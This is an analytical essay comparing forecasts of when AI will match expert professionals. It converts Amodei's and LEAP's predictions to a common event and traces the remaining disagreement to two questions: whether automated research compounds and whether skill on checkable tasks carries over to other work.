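If forecasters always said "about 20 years", their median date would move one year later every year. Metaculus's median has instead moved nearly four decades earlier since 2020. But three groups of experts gave medians exactly 24 years away in 2022, 2023 and 2026, even though AI improved enormously in between. That looks like the old habit of saying "about 20 years". It may also be a coincidence, because the groups forecast different events, the 2023 figure is a compromise between two very different sets of answers, and LEAP's median is about 31 years away without the "before 2100" condition.

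### Converting Amodei's forecast and LEAP's to the same event

Amodei's and LEAP's forecasts both concern mental work, so they are better suited than most to being converted to a common event. That event is the first AI anywhere, including inside a company, to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Step | Amodei | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Published date | January 2027 to January 2028 | 2050 |
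| Drop the condition "before 2100" | No change | About 2057 |
| Drop the panel's agreement, worth up to 10 years | No change | 2047 to 2057 |
| Drop the need for a commercial release | No change | A few months earlier |
| Allow for leaders' past lateness | January 2027 to January 2032 | No change |
| Go from Nobel-level intellect to every non-physical occupation | Unknown | No change |

The ten years for the panel's agreement come from the tournament experts' two dates. The allowance for lateness uses Todd's rule that things leaders expect in six months take six to 18 months. That is up to three times as long, so one to two years could become as much as three to six.

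The published dates were 22 or 23 years apart, and after the conversion they are between 15 and 30 years apart. The definitions and conditions therefore explain at most part of the gap, and correcting for them might widen it. LEAP's date becomes later without its condition and earlier without the panel's vote.

The conversion is least reliable in the last row. The AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and thinks AI that can do all white-collar work might follow within months. A skeptic might allow decades for the same step, for example because an AI that could win a Nobel Prize in chemistry might still be poor at running a sales team. Filling in the row requires deciding whether skill at research carries over to other work, which is a large part of the two sides' disagreement.

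Amodei also gave no probability. The table treats his forecast as a median, but if he meant a 20% chance, it would be much closer to LEAP's. There is also no way to adjust LEAP's date for the panel's record of underestimating benchmark scores, for a deliberate slowdown, or for METR's report on Anthropic, which came out six months after the panel answered.

### The disagreement that remains

The fairest comparison available is between two people who forecast the same event in the same month. In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. Their odds differ by a factor of at least four, and different definitions or forecast dates cannot explain that gap.

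Researchers disagree even more widely within a single survey. Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and found that a quarter of respondents thought automation by 2048 had less than a 1% chance, while another quarter thought it had more than a 60% chance. Some of this gap comes from asking about tasks in one question and occupations in another, but a gap this large must also reflect different beliefs about AI.

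Much of the difference depends on whether automated research compounds, which alone can shift a forecast by a decade. Sarma and colleagues describe some researchers who think ten years or more could pass between full automation of AI research and superintelligence, because ideas get harder to find or chips and data run short. In the AI Futures Project's model, superintelligence comes only a year or two after the full automation of coding, an earlier milestone than full automation of AI research.

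Most people on both sides accept that AI could do AI research. Field and colleagues found that 20 of the 25 researchers they interviewed considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the researchers disagreed about when it would happen. In a pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon become about three times as fast, so that what took six years from 2018 to 2024 would take two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. In scenarios where AI outperforms people on month-long research projects, the estimate rose to 18%, presumably for the superforecasters, since the experts' estimate was already higher. So even if AI became that good at research, most of these forecasters would still think such a large speed-up unlikely.

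The forecasters gave these answers before the November report on Anthropic, in which METR put the speed-up at about 2x and did not rule out 3x, the pace in the pilot study. Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has. This evidence makes a large speed-up more likely than it looked to the forecasters. But it covers only one company and about one year, and claiming that the speed-up will compound for a few more years goes much further.

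The other large disagreement is about whether AI's skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to the rest of human work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested this on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from an official US list of what workers do, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. They found that AI improved gradually across most tasks, which they call a "rising tide". They found little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a few kinds of task without improving much at others.

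AI has been getting better at ordinary office tasks, but more slowly than at mathematics. On office tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to just above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The odds of success grew from 1.5 to about 2.3, or by a factor of 1.4 a year. On FrontierMath, the odds grew by a factor of 2.2 during 2025 and far faster in 2026. If the odds on office tasks kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, the success rate would reach about 94% by the end of 2030, in the middle of the 88% to 97% that Mertens and colleagues project for most text-based tasks.

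This is good evidence that AI is improving at more than mathematics and programming, but weaker evidence for AGI in 2030. The evaluators asked whether the work was of minimally sufficient quality, whereas LEAP's definition requires AI to beat nine out of ten professionals. The study also leaves out tasks that a language model can't attempt, and a job is more than a series of 90-minute assignments. As Sarma and colleagues point out, an AI that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%.

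A forecaster can doubt that today's methods are enough and still expect AGI before 2050. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. To arrive at a mid-century date, a forecaster also has to expect the missing ideas to take decades to find, even with AI's help.

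The answers to these two questions account for much of the range. Someone who thinks that research compounds and that skill carries over will get dates like the AI Futures Project's. Someone who thinks only that research compounds should expect superhuman AI researchers within a few years but might put AGI much later. If skill carries over but research doesn't compound, the 2030s are more likely, as Metaculus users expect. A forecaster who doubts both will be closer to LEAP's date. But the questions are connected, because if AI makes research several times faster, researchers are also more likely to learn soon how to teach it the skills it lacks.
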